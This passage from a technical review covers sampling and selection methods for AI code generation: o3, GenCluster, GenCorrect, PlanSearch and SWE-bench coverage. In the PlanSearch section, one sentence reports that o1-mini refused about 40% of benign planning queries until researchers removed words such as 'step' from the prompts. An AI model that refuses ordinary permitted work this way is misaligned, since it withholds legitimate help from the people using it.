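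OpenAI calls the learned strategies a "more than adequate replacement" for the hand-built pipeline. The scores support this for the system as a whole, but o3 also had more training and newer data than o1-ioi, so the contribution of self-checking can't be determined from them. The o3 system also still used sampling. It drew about a tenth as many samples as o1-ioi, or fewer if o1-ioi's 10,000 were per subtask, but a thousand programs per problem is still a large search. Submitting the 50 with the most computation is also a crude selection rule.

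On Codeforces, o3 used a less crude selection rule and reached a rating of 2724, higher than that of 99.8% of competitors. According to an appendix to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, a learned scoring function ranked 1,162 samples per problem, and the system could submit ten. The appendix also lists how many of the samples were correct for each of 102 problems. These counts add up to the following totals.

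| What o3 submits | Problems solved, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 46 on average |
| Ten random samples | 62 on average |
| Ten samples chosen by the scoring function | 73 |
| All 1,162 samples | 79 |

A single sample from o3 solves 45% of these problems, most of which would have been far beyond AlphaCode, but sampling and selection still raise the number solved from 46 to 73. The scoring function closed about two-thirds of the gap between ten random submissions and full coverage. It sometimes found very rare correct samples, as on one problem where only 6 of the 1,162 samples were correct and the first submission was one of them. No selection method could have solved the 23 problems that had no correct sample.

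The number of samples o3 needed was also not closely tied to how hard people found a problem. Of the 1,162 samples, 9 were correct for a problem rated 1700, while 1,059 were correct for a harder one rated 2700.

### GenCluster

For o3, OpenAI had dropped most of its hand-built pipeline. A group at NVIDIA returned to a hand-built pipeline for models that anyone can download. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's system, GenCluster, which they ran on the 2025 olympiad with OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-120b. The gold threshold that year was 438.3 points.

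The first half of GenCluster closely follows o1-ioi. The researchers split the six problems into 39 subtasks, and the model writes up to 5,000 C++ programs for each. The model also writes 100 input generators and 100 validators per subtask, and the system collects 100 inputs that at least 75% of the validators accept. The system then groups programs that produce identical outputs on these inputs and discards a cluster if its programs crash or print nothing on any input.

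GenCluster then ranks the clusters by how many matches their representatives win in a tournament. Each cluster's representative is its program with the longest chain of thought, and it faces ten randomly chosen others. In each match, gpt-oss-120b reasons about the problem and both programs, then picks the better one. The two programs appear in random order because language models tend to favour an answer for its position. Finally, the system works backwards through each problem's subtasks, starting with the last, which is usually the hardest. For each subtask, it submits programs from the top clusters one at a time until it solves the subtask or uses up its submissions.

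GenCluster scored 332.27 points with 50 programs per subtask and 446.75 with 5,000. That is 57 points for each tenfold increase in samples, so the roughly logarithmic growth seen with AlphaCode continued with a reasoning model. The higher score would have placed the system 26th among the contestants, but it is only eight points above the gold threshold and comes from a single run, while the other scores are averages over five runs.

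Samadi and colleagues also calculated what the same samples would have scored without a limit on submissions. The gap between the two scores was modest with 50 samples and grew with the number of samples. Generating more programs raises coverage, but it also gives the selector more wrong programs to reject. For 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program was in one of the 50 highest-ranked clusters. But the 50 submissions for each problem are shared among its subtasks, 6.5 on average, which leaves about eight per subtask.

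Generating the 195,000 programs took about 7.3 billion tokens, or roughly 37,000 per program, and the tournament used to choose among them took another 7.3 billion.

### Why the largest cluster failed

Samadi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing submissions from the same 5,000 programs per subtask.

| Selection method | IOI 2025 score |
|---|---|
| Longest chain of thought, no clusters | 277.36 |
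| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| Random, no clusters | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs most programs agree with | 314.22 |
| Tournament, random representatives | 406.49 |
| Tournament, ranked by the judge's average score | 441.11 |
| Tournament, ranked by wins | 446.75 |

Submitting programs from the largest clusters first, which had worked for AlphaCode, did no better here than picking programs at random. Samadi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the problems, since correct programs don't form a majority when a model rarely solves a problem.

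Suppose, for example, that 10 of the 5,000 programs for a subtask are correct, and that most of the others follow one of a dozen plausible but wrong ideas. Eight random submissions include a correct program only 1.6% of the time. Submitting from the eight largest clusters doesn't help either, because each wrong idea accounts for more than ten programs. On an easy subtask, where 60% of the programs are correct, both methods succeed almost at once. Cluster size helps only on subtasks of intermediate difficulty, where correct programs are a minority but still form one of the larger clusters.

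AlphaCode reached that middle ground because it filtered on the example tests first. At its average pass rate of 0.73%, about 37 of 5,000 programs pass, and a group of 10 correct ones would probably be the largest. GenCluster removes programs that don't compile or produce output, and clusters the rest. Filtering on the examples might not have helped it much, though, since a reasoning model sees them in its prompt and can work through them before answering. The model's wrong programs are therefore more likely to pass the examples and fail only on the hidden tests.

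Finer clusters don't solve the problem. When Samadi and colleagues used more test inputs, the clusters separated good programs from bad ones more cleanly but became smaller and more numerous. If a task accepts several right answers, correct programs may even land in different clusters because they print different answers.

Having a judge rank the same clusters by tournament, instead of ranking them by size, raised the score by 147 points. The judge predicts from the code which program is more likely to be correct, without running either one, much as a programmer reviews a design. GenCluster therefore runs programs on test inputs to group the candidates and uses reasoning to select among them. The researchers warn that the judgements are noisy and that style or length may sway them. Going from one match per cluster to ten improved the score, but further matches added little, so the judge's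 errors are not all random ones that repetition would average out.

The worst method in the table is close to the one OpenAI used for o3, which was to submit the samples that used the most computation, so a selection rule that suits one model may harm another. For gpt-oss-120b, a long chain of thought may be a sign that the model was stuck. Choosing the longest chain of thought did help within a cluster, where it scored 40 points more than choosing a representative at random.

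Better selection couldn't have made up for a weak set of samples. Of the four open-weight models tested, only gpt-oss-120b could have won gold with 5,000 programs per subtask and unlimited submissions. Qwen3-235B-A22B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did better than the smaller gpt-oss-20b with few samples but gained less from additional ones. It also stopped improving when allowed more than about 48,000 tokens of reasoning, while the gpt-oss models kept improving up to their limit of 120,000. In these experiments, the models that made better use of longer reasoning also gained more from additional samples.

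### GenCorrect: revision between submissions

Up to this point the systems used the judges' verdicts mainly to decide which program to submit next. Some of the same NVIDIA researchers then used them to write new programs. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, call the method GenCorrect. It works in up to five rounds:

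1. The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the system compiles them.
2. The system chooses ten that differ as much as possible. Starting from one program, it repeatedly adds the candidate c that maximises min [1 − sim(c, z)], where z ranges over the programs already chosen and sim measures how much of their text two programs share. It assigns every other program to the most similar of the ten, then takes from each group the one that ranks highest on simple signs of completeness.
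3. It submits the ten and receives a score for every subtask.
4. It records the best score so far on each subtask and puts these scores, with a few of the earlier programs, into the prompt for the next round.

In this standard form, GenCorrect never runs the candidates on test inputs, so the judges do all the testing. Its variety comes from the text of finished programs, whereas the PlanSearch system samples different plans first. But from the second round on, GenCorrect does prompt the model to plan: it must pick one subtask that still has points to gain and explain an approach sufficient for it before writing the code. The model may ignore the earlier programs and start again.

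o1-ioi and GenCluster had people split each problem into subtasks and sampled each subtask separately. GenCorrect gives the model the whole problem and lets it choose. Five rounds on six problems require at most 6,000 programs, about 3% of the 195,000 that GenCluster generated.

Ficek and colleagues used GenCorrect with two models they had trained for programming contests. Nano-CC has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active per token, and Ultra-CC has 550 billion, with 55 billion active. The researchers started from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models and trained them on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's solutions to 22,000 problems, including its reasoning. They then trained Nano-CC further with reinforcement learning. The two models' scores on IOI 2025 were as follows.

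| Model | One sample per problem | 200 samples, all submitted | GenCorrect, 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano before contest training | 130 | 272 | – |
| Nano-CC | 291 | 461 | 468 |
| Ultra before contest training | 273 | – | – |
| Ultra-CC | 304 | 505 | 502 |

Training and sampling raised the small model's score by similar amounts. Training alone added 161 points, and drawing 200 samples from the untrained model added 142. Together they added 331, slightly more than their sum, so neither made the other unnecessary. The larger model had less to gain from training, and drawing 200 samples added 201 points to its single-sample score.

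Training on the DeepSeek solutions raised Nano's score from 130 to 280, and reinforcement learning added the last 11 points. In each step of reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 programs for every problem, and a program earned a reward only if it got full marks. This method also generates programs and tests them, but it uses the results to change the model instead of to choose a submission. It has a similar weakness, because a problem provides no signal when all 16 programs fail or all 16 succeed. Reinforcement learning did not replace what Nano could learn from a stronger model's solutions, since 30 steps of it on the untrained Nano raised the score only to about 149.

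The effect of revision is harder to isolate. Nano-CC averaged 360.6 points after the first round of GenCorrect and 468.2 after the fifth, while Ultra-CC rose from 343.9 to 502.0. But the later rounds also add 800 candidates and 40 submissions per problem, which would have raised the score without any feedback. A fairer test would compare GenCorrect with 50 programs chosen by the same rule from 1,000 independent samples. GenCorrect with 50 submissions did about as well as submitting 200 independent samples, so feedback and repeated selection together made up for having a quarter as many submissions.

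Results from the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) suggest that GenCorrect's gains depend on the kind of feedback it receives. Teams of three university students have five hours to work on a set of problems, and a program earns nothing unless it passes every hidden test. On the 12 problems of the 2025 finals, GenCorrect raised the average number solved from 8.6 to 9.4 for Nano-CC and from 9.0 to 9.6 for Ultra-CC, which stopped improving after two rounds. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a plain pass or fail provides less information for revision than a score for each subtask. If so, GenCorrect's success at the IOI is partly due to the problem setters, whose subtasks form a series of intermediate goals.

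The researchers kept the IOI 2025 problems out of their training data. But the teacher model is from 2026 and may have been trained on them, so the 2026 olympiad scores are better evidence.

### The 2026 olympiad

Ficek and colleagues ran a modified Ultra-CC during IOI 2026 in August, before the problems were public. They followed the contestants' rules, with the same hours, no internet access, and at most 50 submissions per problem. The system scored 535.4 points. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the best contestant scored 498.27. Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) gives the same score for the winner, Xu Qiwen. According to Ficek and colleagues, no AI system had outscored every human on an IOI problem set before. The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings, and the system used up to 760 high-end NVIDIA chips at once. The researchers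 describe the result as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, not with equal resources.

One of three changes for the contest was to train Ultra-CC on solutions from a stronger teacher, GLM-5.2. This raised its single-sample score on IOI 2025 from 50.7% to 59.4% of the available points.

They then gave up most of that gain to make the model faster. Storing its parameters at lower precision and changing how it generates text made it 3.7 times as fast, but its single-sample score fell to 52.8%, a loss of about 40 points out of 600. Going from one sample to 200 had raised Ultra-CC's score by 201 points, or about 87 for each tenfold increase. At that rate, 3.7 times as many samples would add about 50 points, slightly more than the loss. Gains usually shrink as samples accumulate, so the margin may have been smaller, but speed also mattered because the rounds had to fit into a five-hour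 session with three problems.

For the final round they increased the number of candidates from 200 to 1,000 and brought back part of GenCluster's method. The model wrote input generators, validators and a scoring script for the problem, and the system ran every candidate on 100 generated inputs and submitted the ten highest-ranked. This expansion probably mattered little. In five runs after the contest, the standard version of GenCorrect, with 200 programs in every round, averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the live result is well within the normal variation. The lowest of those scores is just below Xu's, so the same method could have lost to him in another run.

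The live system generated at most 1,800 programs per problem, compared with an average of 32,500 for GenCluster the year before. If each program took about 84,000 tokens, as a similar version of the model used on IOI 2025, the whole contest required roughly 0.9 billion tokens, compared with 14.6 billion for GenCluster and its tournament, even though each program involved more than twice as much reasoning.

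Single samples have also become much stronger, which leaves fewer points for search to add. On IOI 2025, GLM-5.2 scores 396 points (66%) with one program per problem. That is 42 points short of a gold medal, but more than GenCluster scored with 50 programs per subtask.

### Closed systems

Less is known about the most successful commercial systems. At IOI 2025, OpenAI's entry scored 533.29 points under the usual limits on time and submissions, 87 more than GenCluster. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* reports that it finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants. OpenAI hadn't trained a model for the contest and used several general-purpose reasoning models together, the best of which had also reached gold-medal level at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI did not disclose how many programs the models wrote or how the system chose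 among them.

At the ICPC finals a few weeks later, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI wrote that the system chose its own submissions with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its first submission was correct for 11 problems, and it solved the hardest on its ninth submission. The submission counts don't show how many programs the system sampled. o3 also made few failed submissions on Codeforces, after a scoring function had ranked more than a thousand programs per problem.

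Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems at the same finals. Lin and Cheng (2025) write in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that several Gemini agents each propose a solution, run code and tests, and then revise their solutions based on all the attempts. This combines parallel sampling with revision, as GenCorrect does, but Lin and Cheng don't give the number of agents or attempts. The organisers confirmed that the submitted programs were correct but did not examine the system.

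One of those programs solved a problem that no university team solved. The task was to find the fastest way to fill a set of reservoirs through a network of ducts, each of which could be open, closed or partly open. There are infinitely many settings, so a program cannot try them all. Gemini's solution gives each reservoir a priority, finds the best setting for given priorities by dynamic programming, and then searches for the priorities that constrain the flow most. AlphaCode's samples improved greatly when researchers wrote this kind of insight into the problem statement. Gemini had to supply it itself, though nobody outside the company knows how many attempts that took. Under a post by jonathanirvings on Codeforces, an anonymous commenter counted 17 submissions for Gemini's ten problems and asked how many solutions the agents had generated, but nobody in the discussion answered.

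OpenAI disclosed slightly more about its entry in the 2026 finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, the system solved all five problems, while the best human contestant scored about half as many points. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said that it consisted of a model and a small harness for using more computation while working on a problem. After two hours and multiple attempts, the system still had two problems left, and it solved the first of them after about three hours. Psyho, a competitive programmer who followed the contest, observed that the AI is no longer helpless when it doesn't find a solution quickly. It can now use hours of additional search on the hardest problems.

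## PlanSearch: sampling plans before programs

A thousand samples from one model may contain only a handful of different ideas. AlphaCode used random tags to vary its samples, and GenCorrect submits finished programs whose text differs. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) describes PlanSearch, which varies the plan before generating any code.

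They trace the repetition partly to post-training, which turns a raw "base" model into an assistant and often rewards it for giving one correct answer. The assistant version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite solves more problems than the base version with one sample, but fewer with many. On two sets of short Python tasks, the base versions of all three models tested caught up with or overtook their assistant versions as the number of samples grew. On harder contest problems, only the base version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite did.

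### From observations to programs

PlanSearch first asks the model for observations about the problem, much like hints, and usually gets three to six. "Mocha and Math", the AlphaCode problem about combining mirrored numbers with bitwise AND, can serve as an invented example. The model might offer these four observations:

- A: Choosing two neighbouring numbers replaces both with their AND.
- B: A bit that is present in every number survives every operation.
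- C: No operation makes a number larger.
- D: The first move must involve the largest number.

The system forms every subset of at most two observations, so four observations give 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 subsets, counting the empty one. It shows the model the problem with each subset and asks for new observations that build on it. From A and B together, the model could derive that moves on neighbouring pairs can spread the AND of the whole sequence to every position, and that no number can fall below that value. The system then combines the new observations in the same way. A subset containing these two leads directly to the solution, which is to print the AND of all the numbers.

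Observation D is false, because the best result is still reachable after any first move. PlanSearch has no step for removing such errors. A sketch based on D will probably lead to a program that fails the tests, wasting a few samples.

For each final combination, the model writes a solution sketch in ordinary language. The system then tells the model to assume the sketch is wrong, criticize it, and write another. The model turns every sketch into pseudocode and then into Python, because in a single step it might ignore the observations and return to its usual solution. Four observations at each stage give 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 programs, and five give 512. In practice PlanSearch usually produced 300 to 400.

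PlanSearch turns every sketch into code and uses tests to choose among the resulting programs, without first comparing the sketches or predicting which will work. The model may do some planning inside each sketch, but the system around it only collects proposals.

### Results on LiveCodeBench

Wang and colleagues tested the method on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems labeled by date. They used only problems from May to September 2024, after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ended. They also tested a simpler method, IdeaSearch, in which the model writes a new solution sketch for each attempt and then codes it in a separate call.

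| Model | pass@1 | pass@200, plain sampling | pass@200, IdeaSearch | pass@200, PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 59.4% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 70.4% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 65.9% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 91.3% |

The paper's abstract compares Claude's 77.0% with 41.4% for a single sample from DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and 60.6% for repeated sampling from GPT-4o. Without PlanSearch, Claude scored 40.3% with a single sample and 55.6% with repeated sampling, so PlanSearch added 21.4 points to its coverage at 200 samples.

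Most of that gain doesn't need the tree of observations. IdeaSearch alone added 14.6 of Claude's 21.4 points, and between half and four-fifths of the gain for the other three models without built-in reasoning. Writing a new sketch before each program already makes the samples considerably more varied.

PlanSearch also uses more tokens per sample, averaging 1,428 across the benchmarks against 244 for a plain sample, nearly six times as many. Wang and colleagues found that PlanSearch became the better choice at about 10,000 tokens per problem, enough for 41 plain samples or seven PlanSearch samples. Claude's coverage under plain sampling rose by about 6.6 points for each tenfold increase in samples. If that rate continued, using PlanSearch's tokens for plain samples would bring Claude to about 61%, and reaching 77% would take roughly 330,000 samples. This is a long extrapolation, but it gives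 an idea of how many extra samples would replace the sketches for this model.

With only one attempt, PlanSearch often did worse than plain sampling, most clearly for Claude. Varying the ideas lowers the chance of the model's most likely solution and raises the chance of rare ones, which can reduce pass@1 but improve results over many attempts. Wang and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with three hypothetical problems. A model that solves them with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90% has a pass@1 of 53%, while one with probabilities of 5%, 10% and 25% has a pass@1 of 13%. With 20 attempts, averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over the problems gives 67% for the first model and 84% for the second.

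The 200-sample scores assume perfect selection, but filtering on the example tests let PlanSearch with Claude reach 77.1% within 20 submissions.

### Whether the sketch decides the outcome

Two experiments tested how much GPT-4o-mini's success depends on the sketch. In one, the researchers drew 1,000 programs per problem from the larger GPT-4o and kept the problems with at least one passing program. A language model then described a passing program in words, at various lengths, and GPT-4o-mini received the description with the problem. A ten-token description raised its solve rate significantly, and longer ones raised it further.

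A long description may reveal details of the code as well as the idea, but ten tokens can hold little more than the name of an approach. The small model could therefore write many programs whose central idea it had failed to find. The experiment leaves out every problem that GPT-4o could not solve in 1,000 attempts, so it doesn't show that a hint would be enough for those.

The other experiment used the model's own sketches. GPT-4o-mini wrote five sketches per problem and then 25 programs from each. The researchers dropped problems that the model always or never solved, which left 75 problems and 375 sketches. When they grouped the programs by sketch, the solve rates moved towards 0% or 100%. On a problem with an overall solve rate of 40%, for example, two sketches might succeed nearly every time and three almost never. If luck in the coding decided the outcome, all five sketches for a problem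 would succeed about equally often.

For such problems, drawing 25 programs from one bad sketch is little better than drawing one. Five programs from five sketches have a much better chance of solving the problem, which is the strongest reason to sample plans instead of code. But the result comes from problems of intermediate difficulty for one small model. It doesn't show that coding is easy once the plan is right, and later work found many exceptions.

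### Diversity as a limit on sampling

To measure how far ideas varied, Wang and colleagues took 40 programs per problem and had GPT-4o-mini judge, for each pair, whether both used the same idea. The diversity score is

D = 1 − (pairs with the same idea) / (all pairs).

Forty programs make 780 pairs. If the programs split evenly among four ideas, 180 pairs share an idea and D is 0.77. If 37 programs use one idea and the other three each use their own, there are still four ideas, but 666 pairs share an idea and D falls to 0.15.

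Across models and methods, D correlated strongly with the relative gain from pass@1 to pass@200. This supports the explanation, but the correlation partly reflects the choice of measure, because a method that lowers pass@1 increases its relative gain even if pass@200 stays the same. Strong models also have less room to improve. Plain sampling raised o1-mini's score by 31% of its starting value and Claude's by 38%. Yet o1-mini, a reasoning model with low measured diversity, solved 70% of the problems it had missed on average with one sample, compared with 26% for Claude.

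PlanSearch raised o1-mini's score of 90.8% by only half a percentage point. Wang and colleagues suggest that combining search methods brings diminishing returns, since o1-mini already searches in its chain of thought. They also suggest that the benchmark had too few unsolved problems left to show a difference. The model refused about 40% of PlanSearch's queries until the researchers removed words such as "step" from the prompts. The test does not show whether PlanSearch would help a reasoning model on problems that are hard for it.

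Newer models still produce repetitive programs. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) drew 50 samples from each of 24 models on 1,000 contest problems. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different programs in a set. A set of n programs scores 1 if they are all identical and n if they are all completely unlike. Human solutions scored 14.27. The model with the most varied programs, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84, although it supplied about twice as many programs per problem as the human set.

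Pooling all 24 models raised the score only to 6.69, because the models tended to favour the same approaches, usually those most popular with people. Asking a single model, Gemma 4 31B, to write a solution different from its earlier ones raised the score to 8.83. In a comparison of 25 correct programs from this method with 25 from people, the model's programs were 70.5% as varied. Raising the temperature helped less and made the weaker models produce fewer correct answers. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) similarly reports that temperature changed the wording of HumanEval solutions, but passing programs stayed close to a few common templates.

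Jangra and Muresan's comparison mostly concerns variety among correct programs, so it doesn't show how many more problems the extra variety would solve. When the researchers told a model to use an approach it didn't normally use, its programs matched that approach 34.7% of the time, up from 15.4% without the instruction. The figure for the model's usual approach was 93.8%. Any system that samples plans may therefore get less variety in its programs than in its plans.

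Training can also increase variety. In *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025), fine-tuning a small Qwen model on several different solution paths per problem gave a higher pass@16 on HumanEval than fine-tuning on randomly chosen single solutions.

### Explicit plans in later studies

*Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2023) reported that asking for one plan before the code gave relative gains of up to 25.4% in pass@1 over direct generation. With newer models, the gain has often vanished.

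Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, tested 19 models on 83 problems from university-level contests. Each model attempted each problem once directly, then once with an editorial it had written, and then once with an editorial by the problem's setter or tester. An editorial explains the algorithm and why it works.

| Model | No written plan | Own plan | Expert's plan |
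|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| o3 | 51.8% | 45.8% | 63.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 41.0% | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21.7% | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

GPT-5's 1.2-point gain from its own plan amounts to one problem. DeepSeek-R1 is a real exception, and did slightly better with its own editorials than with the experts'. On average, though, a model's own plan made no difference, while an expert's added 14.5 points. Reasoning models such as o3 already work through an approach before answering, and a separate editorial may only commit them to a mistake. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) offers a similar explanation for why GPT-5 models gained nothing from an explicit reasoning stage before the code.

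An experienced contestant also checked 22 of the editorials, which GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had written. Fifteen had a correct algorithm, and 12 of those led to accepted programs. Of the other three programs, two were too slow and one crashed. None of the seven incorrect editorials led to an accepted program. This agrees with the sketch experiments, where wrong plans nearly always led to failed programs. But on the hardest third of the problems, even an expert's plan raised the average solve rate only from 8.0% to 16.5%, so many models could not implement an algorithm they were given.

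*Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) assigned the plan and the code to different models. On 175 LiveCodeBench problems from early 2025, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% without a plan and 66.9% with its own plans. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 65.1% without a plan, 56.6% with its own plans and 73.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-5.6 Sol's plans also raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 24.6% to 50.1%.

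The researchers switched off the models' thinking modes, limited plans to 2,048 tokens, and told the planner to leave out alternatives and deliberation. A planner that can't reconsider may settle on a bad algorithm early, so the results probably understate what a model can gain from planning for itself. They still fit the pattern in Hadhoud and colleagues' study, where a plan helps most when it contains something the coder would not have found. Using a stronger reasoning model as the planner doesn't guarantee such a plan. In *Review Beats Planning* (2026), a reasoning model's plans introduced errors in 15 of 164 HumanEval+ problems, and the coding model did worse with the plans than on its own. Having the reasoning model review the finished code did improve the results.

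These failures are consistent with PlanSearch's main result because they mostly concern one plan and one program, a setting in which PlanSearch often did worse than plain sampling. Its advantage came from trying many plans and using tests to reject the bad ones. That makes search and planning complementary for contest problems, though trying hundreds of complete plans would take far more compute for planner agents that divide up a browser project.

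Evidence from other kinds of programming also suggests that searching over plans, or correcting them, works better than trusting a single plan. *MutaGReP* (2025) plans code that uses an existing repository's functions by searching a tree of possible plans. With GPT-4o, this improved the average score by 15.8% over giving the model only the request, while developing a single plan step by step improved it by 7.6%. The score measures overlap with reference code, so it doesn't establish that the programs worked. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) used execution to judge programs for graphics processors over several generations. Separate plans made the results worse when the model wrote them without feedback from earlier runs. Plans based on that feedback improved the success rate, especially for models with weaker reasoning, but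 randomly assigned feedback made every model's results worse.

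## Repeated attempts at fixing real repositories: SWE-bench

Contest solvers start from an empty file, but most professional programmers change existing code, often because a user has reported a fault. SWE-bench tests language models on this kind of work. Each task consists of a real bug report or feature request, a repository (a project's complete source code) with up to several thousand files, and a hidden set of tests. The model has to produce a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add. Researchers have sampled many patches per task, much as AlphaCode sampled programs. But a bug report rarely comes with tests like the examples AlphaCode used as a filter, so researchers have had to find other ways to select a patch.

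### How the benchmark works

For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed changes, from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each change and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

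For each task, the model receives the issue, which averages 195 words, and the code as it stood before the fix. The evaluators apply the model's patch and run two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests check whether the patch solves the reported problem, and the pass-to-pass tests check that existing features still work. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that one failed test in either group makes the attempt a failure. A partial fix therefore earns no credit, unlike a partial solution at the informatics olympiad.

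The average repository has 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files, not counting tests. The developers' own fix adds or removes 32.8 lines on average, in 1.7 files, or about one line for every 13,000 in the repository. The typical fix is probably smaller, because a few very large patches (one has 5,888 lines) raise the average.

The project's developers chose the architecture, the data structures and the interfaces before the issue arose. The model only has to find the right place and work out a local change that fits the surrounding code. Good results on SWE-bench can't show that sampling replaces program design, because the design is part of the input.

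Finding the code that needs to change is itself difficult. In the first experiments, a standard text search selected the files to show the model. With room for 27,000 tokens, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96% of the tasks with this search. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the developers had edited, it solved 4.8%, and when they also hid most of the code the developers had not changed, it solved 5.9%.

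Most sampling experiments use one of two smaller sets. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks, mostly bug fixes, that each require changing only one file. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, has 500 tasks that human annotators judged solvable.

### Coverage with 250 attempts

Brown and colleagues measured coverage on five tasks: two sets of mathematical word problems, formal proofs, contest programs and SWE-bench Lite. On the first four they drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. For SWE-bench Lite, they ran a coding agent 250 times on each issue, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct as the model and Moatless Tools, an open-source set of tools for searching and editing code. Each run took 9.9 steps on average, according to *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which reanalyses the data. The agent solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% in at least one of the 250 attempts. The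 best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

On most of the tasks, an exponentiated power law described the growth of coverage fairly well. The logarithm of the coverage c follows a power of the number of samples k, so that

log(c) ≈ a·k^b, or c ≈ exp(a·k^b).

The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to the data, and both are negative when coverage rises with more samples. A curve through the two SWE-bench Lite figures has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It predicts 27% coverage with five attempts, a little below the measured 29.6%, and 70% with 2,500 attempts.

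*More Bang for the Buck* fits a different curve to the same data, after leaving out 34 issues with unreliable tests. The share of issues still unsolved after k attempts is proportional to k^(−0.12), so making ten times as many attempts solves about 24% of the issues that were left. Halving the unsolved share takes about 320 times as many attempts, compared with about eight times as many for a small Llama model on HumanEval, where the exponent is 0.34. If the curve is applied to the 44% of issues that remain unsolved, it predicts 67% coverage with 2,500 attempts, close to the other estimate. Both estimates are extrapolations, but both suggest that coverage of repository issues rises slowly with further sampling once the easier ones are solved.

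Brown and colleagues also compared models from the same family on contest and mathematics problems. When they plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of samples, the curves had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in horizontal position. Switching to a better model in the same family therefore has roughly the same effect as multiplying the number of samples by a fixed factor.

The first few attempts were also the most economical. At the prices of mid-2024, one DeepSeek attempt on SWE-bench Lite cost $0.0072.

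| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Cost for 300 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

Increasing the number of DeepSeek attempts from one to five added 3.4 percentage points per extra attempt, but the next 245 attempts added only about 0.1 points each and brought the total cost to $540.

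These figures assume that someone runs the hidden tests on every patch and keeps one that passes. Brown and colleagues count SWE-bench Lite among the tasks with automatic verification, which is accurate for grading. When a user reports a new bug, however, the tests that would confirm a fix don't exist yet, because developers usually write them together with the fix. The 56% is therefore an upper limit on what a system could achieve in practice with these samples.

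The hidden tests are unreliable for 34 issues. Rerunning them on the same patch could give a different result, and for 30 of the 34 issues, this happened even with the developers' own fix. Brown and colleagues ran these tests 11 times and took the majority result. When they excluded these issues, coverage grew in much the same way.

### Why voting levels off

Without hidden tests, a system can choose the most common answer or use a reward model, which is trained to score answers. Neither method kept up with coverage on Brown and colleagues' mathematical word problems. Both had stopped improving by around 100 samples, as had a vote weighted by the reward model's scores.

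Voting levels off because additional samples raise coverage mainly by finding rare correct answers, which lose the vote. For the same reason, GenCluster gained nothing by submitting its largest clusters first.

The reward model's failure needs a different explanation. The rare correct answers do not appear to have been lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers and found it sound in more than 90% of them, including most of those for the hardest problems. A better verifier could therefore have used the reasoning to help identify correct answers.

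They measured this plateau only on mathematics, but patches have a similar problem. *EGSS* (2026), a paper on selecting patches, describes "consensus errors", in which several runs of an agent converge on the same plausible but wrong fix. Matching patches are also harder to count than matching numerical answers, since two correct fixes may share hardly any text.

### Existing tests and new tests: Agentless

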